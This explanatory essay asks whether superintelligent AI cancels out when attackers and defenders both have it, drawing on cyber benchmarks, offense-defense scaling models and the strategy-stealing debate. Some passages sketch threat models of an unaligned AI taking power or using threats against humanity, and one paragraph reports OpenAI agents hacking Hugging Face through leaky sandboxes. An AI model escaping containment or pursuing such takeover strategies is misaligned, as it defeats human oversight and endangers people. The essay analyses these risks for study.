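# Whether superintelligent AI cancels out when attackers and defenders both have it

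## What "equally capable" and "cancel out" mean

The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack something with those needed to defend it. Scholars of war have argued about it for nearly fifty years, and a new form of the argument is whether AI that outthinks every human cancels out when attacker and defender both have it. The question applies to invasion and fraud as much as to hacking, though much of the evidence comes from computer security, where both sides already use AI.

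Suppose a software maker and an attacker have the same AI, which finds software flaws better than any human. Millions of people run the maker's program, and the attacker wants to get into their computers. The maker can use the AI to find flaws and repair them, and the attacker can use it to find flaws and break in through them. The AI favors neither of them, but their positions differ. The maker has to repair every flaw that matters and get the repairs onto millions of machines, while the attacker needs only one flaw on one machine that still lacks the repair. But the maker can start before the program goes on sale, when the attacker has no copy to examine.

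The maker's half of this story has largely happened. In April 2026 Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, announced a release that fixed 271 flaws, all found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about) concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed, in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), on the assumption that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. That assumption is important because an attacker with the same model could find and exploit a flaw before users install the fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important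 software, that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and that many other companies would soon have models as capable.

### The terms of the question

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks." Here, a slightly lower standard is enough. The AI must outperform the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking that matters in a conflict. Mythos Preview did not meet that standard even in its specialty. Mozilla rated it as good as the best human researchers, and among the flaws it found, saw none that an elite human couldn't have found. An AI that met the standard would still face limits. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the time needed to try every possible password depends on the available computing power, however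 clever the attacker, and that a thief cannot copy data out of a network faster than the connection allows.

The usual definition of the offense-defense balance, proposed by the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann in 1998, is the amount an attacker must spend to have a given chance of success, divided by the amount the defender must spend. The Course Correct, a 2026 essay series, illustrates the ratio with invented countries. Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, and attacking costs it three times what defending costs Nationplace. The ratio is 3:1, and anything above 1 favors defense. If Countryland wants all the territory, Nationplace must spread its small population across the whole of it, and the ratio falls to 1:1. Against a third, exposed country, the ratio is 1:2. The ratio therefore depends on the attacker, the target and the goal, so a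 claim that "offense has the advantage" is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

The ratio is hard to measure. Lohn mentions cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that vary by six orders of magnitude. Much of the cost is also in people and procedures. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on the scholar Rebecca Slayton's point that the balance depends on what it costs to create and manage a capable organization, and adds that AI will shift the balance toward whichever side's costs it cuts faster.

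Two more terms describe how the roles themselves differ. The *attack surface* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A border or a population also has an attack surface. Initiative is the attacker's freedom to choose the time, place and method. Lohn collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage in computer conflict and nine that defense has it. Three of the attackers' nine are forms of initiative: they choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose. The defenders' nine include their freedom to decide which software to run, which machines to connect and who may log in to what. These are structural asymmetries, meaning differences between the two roles that remain when both sides are equally skilled, so a gain in intelligence shared by both sides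 does not by itself remove them.

### Three kinds of parity

The maker and the burglar might be equal in having the same model, meaning the same trained AI, or the same computing budget to run it on. Or they might be equally good at their jobs, the burglar at breaking in and the maker at keeping burglars out. The experiments so far suggest that two sides can be equal in one of these senses but not in another, though the senses are easy to confuse.

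Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave three AI systems the same 209 publicly known flaws, once to exploit and once to repair, with the same crash reports each time.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

If a maker and a burglar both used Opus 4.7, the burglar would be considerably more successful. With GPT-5.3-Codex, repair appears to lead, although the difference is small enough to be chance. That lead is also weak evidence that the model is good at defense. It made 40 fewer successful attacks than GPT-5.5 and only three fewer repairs, so it leans toward repair mostly because it attacks less well. In five other software environments, whose flaws had no public solutions, repair scores were higher in two and attack scores in three.

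In an earlier test, *BountyBench* (2025), three coding agents did better at defense than at attack. They patched 87.5% to 90% of the flaws they were given to fix and exploited 32.5% to 57.5% of those they were given to attack.

Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Fixing a flaw that has already been identified is a much smaller job than making a program safe. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger job by giving agents code and a description of the threat, but not the type of flaw, its location, or the number of places it occurred. The best agent succeeded 67% of the time with one try and 79% with four. Scoring also mattered in the capture-the-flag competitions described in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), where AI agents attacked and defended machines. The defenders did better than the attackers, but the difference was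 no longer statistically significant when a defense counted only if the machine's normal services kept running.

The same model can also perform better or worse depending on how much its owner spends on running it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that success on its cyber tasks rose steadily with the computing budget, and that the agent solved about 8% of the tasks only when it could process at least ten million tokens (word fragments). AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two long simulated attacks and found that performance rose log-linearly with computing, which means that each time the budget was multiplied by a given factor, progress increased by roughly the same amount. It found no plateau. An attacker who spends ten times as much as the defender on running the same model therefore has, in effect, a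 more capable model. A weaker model can also win if it is faster and the contest is a race, as Lohn notes, or if it is cheaper and the outcome depends on the volume of attacks and defenses.

Equal skill is the hardest kind of parity to define, because attackers and defenders do different jobs. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* holds that an AI defending humanity against a hostile AI would need broadly all the hostile AI's capabilities, though perhaps at a higher or lower level. So a defender could match its opponent in every ability and still fall short of what the defense requires. In board games, we can test for equal skill by having the players swap seats. If each does as well as the other in the same seat, they are equally skilled, even if one seat has an advantage. This is a better test than whether each side wins half the time, which would make equal skill produce equal results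 by definition and teach us nothing about conflict.

### Three ways to cancel out

When people say that two AIs would cancel out, they may mean that the outcome returns to what it was before AI. They may mean that the outcome is a stalemate. Or they may mean only that AI no longer decides the outcome, because both sides have it, and that something else does, such as money, geography, numbers or who moves first.

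A return to the old outcome need not favor attackers and defenders equally. Mozilla describes browser security before 2026 as fought "to a draw" and, on the same page, as dominated by offense. Both descriptions fit because browser makers had given up on removing every usable flaw and aimed to make break-ins so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. If equal AI restored that situation, ordinary criminals would mostly stay out, but well-funded governments would still get in.

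Cheap drones in Ukraine roughly canceled out as an advantage of one army over the other, but they still changed the balance between attack and defense. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) says that drones first helped Ukraine against a larger and better-equipped opponent, and that this advantage eroded once both armies had them. But cheap attacks had begun to force expensive countermeasures, at a cost ratio that one study of the war judged unfavorable to defenders.

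Games make the distinction exact. The value of a game is its result when both players play perfectly. Amir and Evstigneev (2016), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, prove that in any two-player game with alternating moves, nothing hidden and a fixed limit on its length, either the first player can force a win, the second player can, or each can force at least a draw. Two perfect players draw at tic-tac-toe, but the first player wins at Connect Four, where players take turns dropping discs into an upright board of seven columns and six rows until someone lines up four. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, confirmed that the first player wins by starting in the center, and that the second player can delay defeat until the 41st of 42 possible moves at best.

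When two beginners play Connect Four, each wins some of the games. If both become perfect players, the first player wins every time, so equal skill produces a result that is neither even nor the same as before. In tic-tac-toe, the same improvement makes every game a draw, which is even but still a change from when both players made mistakes. The theorem does not apply directly to real conflicts, because they hide information, let both sides move at once and have no agreed last move. But we can still ask what the result of a conflict would be if neither side made avoidable mistakes.

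### Who is the attacker, and where

Most states and many companies both attack and defend, whereas the burglar only attacks and the maker only defends. The Course Correct handles this by multiplying the ratios for each side's attack on the other. Countryland's attack on Nationplace has a ratio of 3:1, which favors defense. Suppose that Nationplace's attack on Countryland, whose plains are exposed, has a ratio of 1:6. The product is 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2. Because this is below 1, each country gets more for its money by attacking than by defending, even Countryland, despite the 3:1 ratio against its attack. Equal AI could lower that product by reducing the cost of attack more than the cost of defense on both sides. Both countries would then have more reason to strike first, even though neither had gained on the other.

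The answer can also change with the field. Lohn reports a rule of thumb that defenders have a three-to-one advantage in ground war and a common belief that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict, and doubts that a single balance is worth defining. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that a given AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another. Biology may be one of the worse cases for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage there and that AI may add to it.

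### Four views

Writers on the subject hold roughly four positions about what happens under parity.

- Equal AI restores the old balance, because whatever one side gains the other gains too.
- Structure decides: once intelligence is equal, the result depends on cost, scale and the number of points to guard. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2021), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, for example, argue from simple models of invasions and cyberattacks that growing investment on both sides favors offense at first and defense later.
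- Defenders gain more, because they can prepare. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks this possible in computer security if defenders use their power to delay and obstruct intruders, and calls it "far from guaranteed."
- Attackers gain more, because they hold the initiative and can choose methods that nobody has prepared for.

Part of the disagreement is about whether perfect play by both attacker and defender would end in a draw, as in tic-tac-toe, or in a win for one side, as in Connect Four, and which side that would be. Another part is about whether defenders can run out of flaws to fix. Mozilla holds that a program like Firefox has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who can find them all will eventually finish, though it warns that this may not hold if AI writes code too complex for people to follow. Lohn suspects that a sufficiently intelligent attacker would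 instead look for an unforeseen way to break an assumption the defense relies on. Even a defender who knows every flaw needs time and money to fix them, and superintelligence may or may not make those less scarce. The two sides may also not be equally free to use their AI. A hospital cannot switch off its machines to install a patch whenever its AI recommends one, while a burglar can let an AI fail a thousand times without serious consequences.

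## The view that equal AI restores the old balance

The simplest reason to expect equal AI to cancel out is that the defender's AI can do whatever the attacker's AI can do. People who hold this view think fears of AI attacks usually come from imagining a much smarter attacker and an unchanged defender.

### Protective AI as police

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, has made this argument since at least 2019. In a Facebook discussion that year, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he claimed that a machine built only to neutralize an evil superintelligent machine "will win every time" if the two have similar computing resources. His reason was that specialized machines always beat general ones.

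In 2024 LeCun told TIME that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, just as police or armies deal with people: "it's my good AI against your bad AI." In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he said that many groups will build AI and that progress will be gradual. He expects some of them to make safe, controllable systems, which people can use against any that go rogue. His argument depends on gradual progress, because if one system suddenly leapt ahead, nobody would have a comparable one to use against it. LeCun still held this view in October 2026. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that he told an audience in Seoul that month that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so no AI with superpowers can suddenly appear and rule humanity.

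The 2019 argument is about parity, but he told TIME that he wanted society to open up AI research so that the good side progresses fastest and "the bad guys always trail behind." A good AI that is ahead of a bad one may well beat it, but we can't infer from that what happens when they are equal.

Specialization is a weak reason to expect the defender to win when both sides have equally capable AI. It might help the defender against a general-purpose AI that has gone wrong by accident, but someone who wants to rob banks can build a specialized machine too. Stopping every method a hostile machine might try is also not obviously a narrower job than finding one method that works.

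The comparison with police has a similar problem. TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. That is true, but American police can usually bring far more force than the person they are confronting, so they aren't an example of parity. They also do much of their work after the crime, which is tolerable when the crime is a burglary but would not be if an attack had killed most of the town.

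In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that if people can build AI smart enough to escape their control, they can build equally powerful AI to set its objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, replied that such detectors tend to be biased, and that if the detector stops learning, the network producing fakes settles on a single kind of output. A protective AI would therefore have to keep learning as its opponent did.

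In 2026, LeCun commented on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test AI. He may be right, but his point is about containment by the AI's owner, not policing by other AI. The incident also raises a difficulty for the policing argument, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, and leading developers are the obvious suppliers of the good AI.

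If LeCun is right, the outcome would be roughly what it was before. Some people would misuse AI, as some commit crimes now, and the authorities would keep the damage within limits.

### Attackers who must also defend

LeCun told Fridman that countries don't use biological weapons because they mostly have no idea how to protect their own populations from them. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, argues more broadly that nearly every attacker also has something to defend. Invaders have to hold the land they conquer, and hackers have to keep other people out of their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and endangers the same people, and may not change the balance of power between them very much.

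Tabarrok offers the theory tentatively. He is much more confident that the offense-defense balance has stayed stable while technology has changed enormously, which is the pattern the theory is meant to explain. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of ten million since the 1970s. Cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the world, though someone in the 1970s might have predicted a catastrophe for computer security if told that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM then had. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which is faster than the economy but in line with it once Tabarrok allows for the growing share of the economy that is online. In biology, the cost of reading a human genome has fallen by a factor of a million, with no noticeable effect on the number of biological attacks or the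 damage they do.

Tabarrok's longest record, the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013, varies widely but shows almost no long-run trend. He asks why the rate was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has the burden of proof, though he allows that AI might cross some threshold that earlier technologies did not.

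There is also an economic reason to expect stability. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would buy any countermeasure that works and costs less than the ships it would otherwise lose, so the more damage an attack could do, the more the defender can afford to spend on stopping it. When accurate long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

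This is a good explanation of why deaths might stay flat, but it makes flat deaths weaker evidence of a stable balance. If attacks become ten times cheaper and defenders spend ten times more to stop them, the number of deaths may not change even though the balance, which is a ratio of costs, has shifted a lot. The explanation also works only if a countermeasure exists and the defender can get it in time.

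Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, makes a related objection to the war data. The balance is specific to a pair of opponents and usually to a territory, while the death rate covers the whole world. Theorists also expect that a shift in either direction could raise the death rate, because easy attack should cause more wars and easy defense should make wars longer and perhaps deadlier, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful political units of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%. That share doesn't look stable, although many things besides the ease of attack could explain the change.

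Second, O'Keefe argues that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. If one state conquers another during a brief period when offense is strong, the losers gain nothing if the balance returns a century later. Their deaths or loss of independence may barely show in a graph of the whole world over six centuries. A temporary advantage also gives the state that holds it a reason to attack before the other side catches up.

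O'Keefe accepts that Tabarrok's explanation holds among states. They are bad at keeping weapons secret, so a state that invents one should expect to face it eventually and has a strong reason to work on a defense. But an AI at war with humanity might not need what humans need. His example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable. Humans would have to build sealed environments at enormous expense, and most would probably die anyway, while an AI that no longer depended on human labor might be harmed very little. It might also build weapons that humans could not understand or operate, or win before anyone had time to copy them.

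The same gap can appear between human opponents. A criminal who breaks into other people's computers through a flaw in Firefox can avoid the flaw himself by using a different browser. He has only a few machines to protect, and no hospital or power station. Tabarrok's explanation fits two states with cities, armies and networks much better than it fits a state and a small gang. Even between two states, as with Countryland and Nationplace, easier attacks can give both a stronger reason to strike first.

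O'Keefe's last argument, that the worst wars have become deadlier, is less convincing. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, and several wars a century have done so since. But a reader of his essay pointed out that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population, by the reader's figure, yet hardly affected the global death rate. O'Keefe agreed that this was a good point.

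Tabarrok, like LeCun, argues that the outcome returns to what it was. His evidence supports a modest form of that claim, that a more powerful technology does not automatically produce more destruction. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who has nothing comparable to lose.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, meaning one that does not want what people want, controls the other 1%. He then divides the humans into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together should have 99% of the total.

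The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. Christiano expects the humans to have AI of their own, so the assumption is about what happens when both sides have comparable AI. If it is true, the outcome depends on what each side started with rather than on AI. The hostile AI would keep its 1% rather than be defeated, and it would keep half the world's resources if it had started with half.

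Christiano took the argument from a result in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and then receives a share of a total fixed at 1. The shares may also depend on a fact that no player knows. A game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares. Taylor proves that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is. With k = 100, this gives Christiano's 99%.

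In the proof, the coalition copies its opponents. It divides itself into k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing group, and leaves any remaining players to do as they like. Each team then picks its actions at random, using the same probabilities as the opponents. There are now k groups of the same size behaving the same way, so by symmetry they have the same expected share. The opponents can therefore expect no more than 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest.

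Players left over after the division can put the majority at a disadvantage. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and then everyone in the larger group pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller group. Two of the five form a team and agree to choose different colors. The other three can copy them by sending one player to red and one to blue, but whichever color the fifth player chooses becomes the larger group. If that color is red, each of the three red players pays $2 and each of the two blue players receives $3. The team of two gains $1, the pair that copied it gains $1, and the fifth player loses $2. The majority of three therefore loses $1 in total, and it would have lost $3 if all its members had chosen the same color. A reply to Taylor notes that in her own setting, a coalition with just under two thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half of the total.

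Taylor saw a larger difficulty in applying the result to the world. The coalition has to know its opponents' strategy to copy it, and the right action depends on where you are and what you have. If your opponent is getting rich from a copper mine, you can't copy him by digging on land with no copper. You would need to work out the general method by which he turned his situation into wealth and apply it to yours, and Taylor did not know how to define that method.

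### What the original proof requires

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an older proof about board games. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. If the strategy ever called for a move she had already made, she could make another arbitrary move instead. As long as an extra move never hurts, she would be guaranteed to win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

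This works for tic-tac-toe, where both players have the same moves with the same results, and an extra mark never hurts. It fails for chess, where a player sometimes loses because she has to move and every move worsens her position. It also fails for the usual form of Go, in which the second player gets bonus points for moving second, so the first player cannot take over the second player's position. In Connect Four an extra disc can hurt because it lets the opponent play in the space above it, so researchers needed a different proof that the first player wins.

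Even where the proof works, it rules out only a guaranteed win for whoever moves second. The first player could still win every time, so the proof does not show that equal players draw. The original proof therefore does not support any of the three meanings of "cancel out."

An attacker and a defender don't get the same results from the same actions. A software maker can search for flaws as an attacker does, but it has no reason to then break into machines. Breaking into a customer's machine would gain the maker nothing, and breaking into the attacker's machine would not protect customers from the next attacker.

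### Where copying fails

Christiano knew his assumption was not exactly true, and he described eleven ways it could fail. Several matter mainly for politics or the very long run, but four directly concern conflict.

O'Keefe also raised the problem of human fragility. People need air, food and protection from disease, and an AI may need none of these. It could start a pandemic or a famine, and the 99 human groups could not hurt it by doing the same.

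Fragility makes threats by a minority more dangerous. An AI with 1% of the resources might be able to threaten something that whoever holds the other 99% would give up a great deal to prevent. The humans can make an equivalent threat only if the AI has something similar to lose. Taylor's theorem does not cover this case, because her players divide a total that never shrinks, and carrying out a threat to destroy half of everything would shrink it.

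Recklessness is different, because the humans could copy the strategy but would not want to. Suppose a new technology offers a large advantage but has a 5% chance of killing everyone. An AI that cares little about that outcome may use it immediately. The humans must either accept the same risk or fall behind while they make the technology safe.

The two sides may also differ in how well they coordinate. Many copies of one AI might act together easily, while human groups quarrel and have laws and customs to follow. Taylor's proof partly addresses this, since her teams need to coordinate only within themselves, not with one another. That is enough if each team can look after its own share, but not if one group's mistake endangers the rest, as when a single careless laboratory lets a disease escape.

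In the comments on Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai added that people may be unable to understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the AI working for them would understand it, because it would know whatever unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful. This answer is reasonable if both sides have equally capable AI. But Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Equally capable aligned AI would not help people who chose to rely on an unaligned one instead.

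Christiano concluded that the assumption is not strictly true but is a usable approximation. He meant people to assume it while examining other questions, such as whether a proposed AI design would lead to an acceptable result. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed that the conclusion follows from the assumption, and he agreed with most of Christiano's list of failures. But he took the list to mean that the assumption is more or less completely false and that people should stop spending time on it.

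Which of them is right depends on what the two sides are trying to do. When both want to accumulate something, such as money or computing power, each can copy most of what the other does, so Christiano's approximation seems reasonable. The approximation is much worse when one side only has to destroy what the other needs. For example, a city can't protect itself from an engineered disease by engineering another one, unless the attacker can also fall ill.

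## The view that structure decides: cost, scale and the number of points to guard

A city trying to stop an engineered disease has a different job from the people who made it, so the same AI may help one side more than the other. People who think structure decides the outcome therefore study how each job changes as both sides get better. An attacker who becomes ten times better may gain more or less than a defender who improves as much, and the difference may depend on how good they both were to begin with.

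### Contest success functions

Economists describe such contests with a contest success function, a formula that turns what each side invests into each side's chance of winning. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, use a simple ratio form. If the attacker invests A and the defender invests D, the attacker wins with probability

Aʳ / (Aʳ + Dʳ)

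The number r sets how much luck matters. When r is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each dollar buys a ticket, so an attacker who spends $3 million against a defender's $1 million wins three times in four. When r is 2, the same attacker wins nine times in ten. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches an auction that the bigger spender always wins.

If AI makes both sides' money go twice as far, A and D both double, the factor of two cancels, and the attacker's chance doesn't change. The same is true for a factor of a thousand. This is the old-balance view written as algebra, but it doesn't prove the view, because anyone who uses this formula has already assumed that only the ratio of the investments matters.

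Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reject that assumption in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, and point out that a 1990s definition of the offense-defense balance also contains it. Under that definition, if $3 million of attack is just enough to offset $1 million of defense, then $6 million must be just enough to offset $2 million. Border walls don't scale this way. A wall along half the border is worth little because invaders can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

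### Armies on a border

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at any of a number of points along the border. The defender does not know which point the attacker will choose, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces. But only so many soldiers can fight at one point before they get in each other's way, and an attacker loses more soldiers than a dug-in defender does.

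For their graphs, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume ten points to guard, room for one unit of force (here called a division) at each, and a loss of two attackers for every defender. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at every point. The attacker sends his whole division to one point, loses two tenths of it, and gets 0.8 of a division through. If each side has two divisions, the attacker fills two points and gets 1.2 divisions through, so equal growth has helped him up to this stage. With four divisions each, however, he gets only 0.8 through. With five he gets nothing through, because the defender has half a division at every point, which is enough to destroy the one division the attacker can fit there.

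Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling: growth at first helps the attacker exploit gaps, then later helps the defender close them. Their example is the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops along the coast and landed so many soldiers that one of the beaches became congested. If both armies had been much smaller, the Allies might not have got enough men ashore to achieve anything inland, and if both had been much larger, Germany could have defended every likely landing site more comfortably.

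Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) present a version of the argument for general readers in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*. They warn that when two armies double in size, "it is not safe to assume that the effect will simply cancel out."

### Software flaws

The search for software flaws follows the same pattern in their model. A program has a fixed number of flaws, and both sides look for them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed.

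Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. For each flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the attacker has 100p(1 − p) usable flaws on average.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | nearly 100% |
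| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | about 0.1 | 9.5% |

When both sides are bad at searching, they rarely find the same flaws. As each side's chance of finding a given flaw rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of flaws that only the attacker finds nearly triples, even though the two sides remain equally good at searching. Above 0.5, that number falls because the defender misses fewer flaws.

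The last column matters more to a defender who must prevent every break-in. When both sides improve from 0.9 to 0.99, the average number of usable flaws falls by a factor of nine, but an attacker who needs only one still has a better than even chance of having it. The defender therefore gains an advantage only when both sides are very skilled. That advantage also requires a stock of flaws that searching can exhaust, and whether such a stock exists is an empirical question.

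Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as equivalent to more investment. On that assumption, AI that improves both sides' searches equally would help attackers up to some point and defenders beyond it. If one side searches better than the other, the gap matters a great deal. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and its maker finds and fixes 99% of them. A burglar who can find 50% of flaws will then find, on average, about half a flaw that the maker missed. If their skills are reversed, the burglar will find about 50. Such gaps may persist. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the largest spenders on computing can keep a performance lead even as capable AI gets cheaper.

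### If both sides run the same model

The table assumes that the two searches are independent. Suppose instead that the maker and the burglar run the same model and that it finds exactly the same flaws for both. The burglar then never finds a flaw that the maker has missed, so he has no usable flaws, whether the model finds 10% of all flaws or 99%.

Between these extremes, the number of usable flaws is 100p(1 − p)(1 − c), where c is the correlation between the two sides' discoveries. At p = 0.5, the burglar has 25 usable flaws if c = 0 but only 5 if c = 0.8. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimized tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, and that this would favor the defender.

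Recent tests support the first half of that suggestion. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models search 20 code repositories and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the repositories' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. The models tended to find the same types of bug as one another, while the maintainers tended to fix different types. Even within a single type, runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. The study looked at bugs in general rather than security flaws, but a maker that relies on human reviewers against a burglar with AI is probably closer to the independent case than one that runs the same model as the burglar.

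Two runs of the same model can find different security flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 known flaws, running each model four times and telling it which files to examine. On average, one run found 68% of what the same model found in four. If an attacker runs the model four times and the defender runs it once, about a third or more of the flaws the attacker finds will be ones the defender missed. To keep up, the defender therefore needs to spend as much as the attacker on running the model, as well as have access to the same one.

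Using a different model helps the attacker too, but the gain in this test was small. One run from each of the four leading models found 68 of the flaws on average, compared with 65 for four runs of the best model. When the models had background information about the code, 11 of the 95 flaws were missed by all ten. A flaw that neither side can find does no harm for now, but a better model may reveal it to both sides at the same time.

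### When the defender can't cover everything

Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, and a large enough investment must give the defender full protection everywhere. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a weak point. The attack as a whole must succeed if and only if it succeeds at one or more points.

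Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works nine times in ten. If the enemy fires 10 missiles, one gets past on average. If it fires 1,000, 100 do. Equal growth in missiles and interceptors keeps helping the attacker, because the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors that don't interfere with one another. Defensive drones might manage it, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

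AI could also improve the interceptors instead of adding more of them. If each one worked 99 times in 100, only 10 of the 1,000 missiles would get through. But AI could also make the missiles better at evasion, and the model can't predict which improvement would be larger.

Garfinkel and Dafoe claim to predict only what happens when both sides get more of a capability they already have. New kinds of weapon are much harder to forecast. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts didn't realize how far machine guns and barbed wire had tilted the balance toward defense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI has so far mostly accelerated or scaled up existing methods of cyberattack instead of creating new ones, so the models fit present conditions fairly well, though they may fit a superintelligent attacker much less well.

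### More points to guard

The number of points to guard can matter as much as how well each is protected. Suppose a defender has 100 points and an attacker tries them all. If each point has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If AI cuts each point's chance of failing to 0.1%, the chance that all 100 hold rises to about 90%. But if the defender also has to guard 1,000 points instead of 100, it falls back to about 37%.

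*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend," although it may also help defenders design less vulnerable ones. AI could well do both, but a company that uses it to write ten times as many programs needs a tenth as many flaws in each to keep the total from rising.

This illustration assumes that the attacker can try every point without using up resources and that the defender can't move its resources around. Economists drop both assumptions in their models of weakest-link contests, where each side decides how much to commit to each point and the defender has to hold them all. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) studied a version in which luck plays a part at each point. They found that with enough points, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage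 at each one. Sometimes its best choice is to surrender without committing any resources.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, analyzed the auction version, where the larger force always wins at each target. They looked for an equilibrium, a pair of plans such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium is the closest thing to perfect play by both sides in such a contest.

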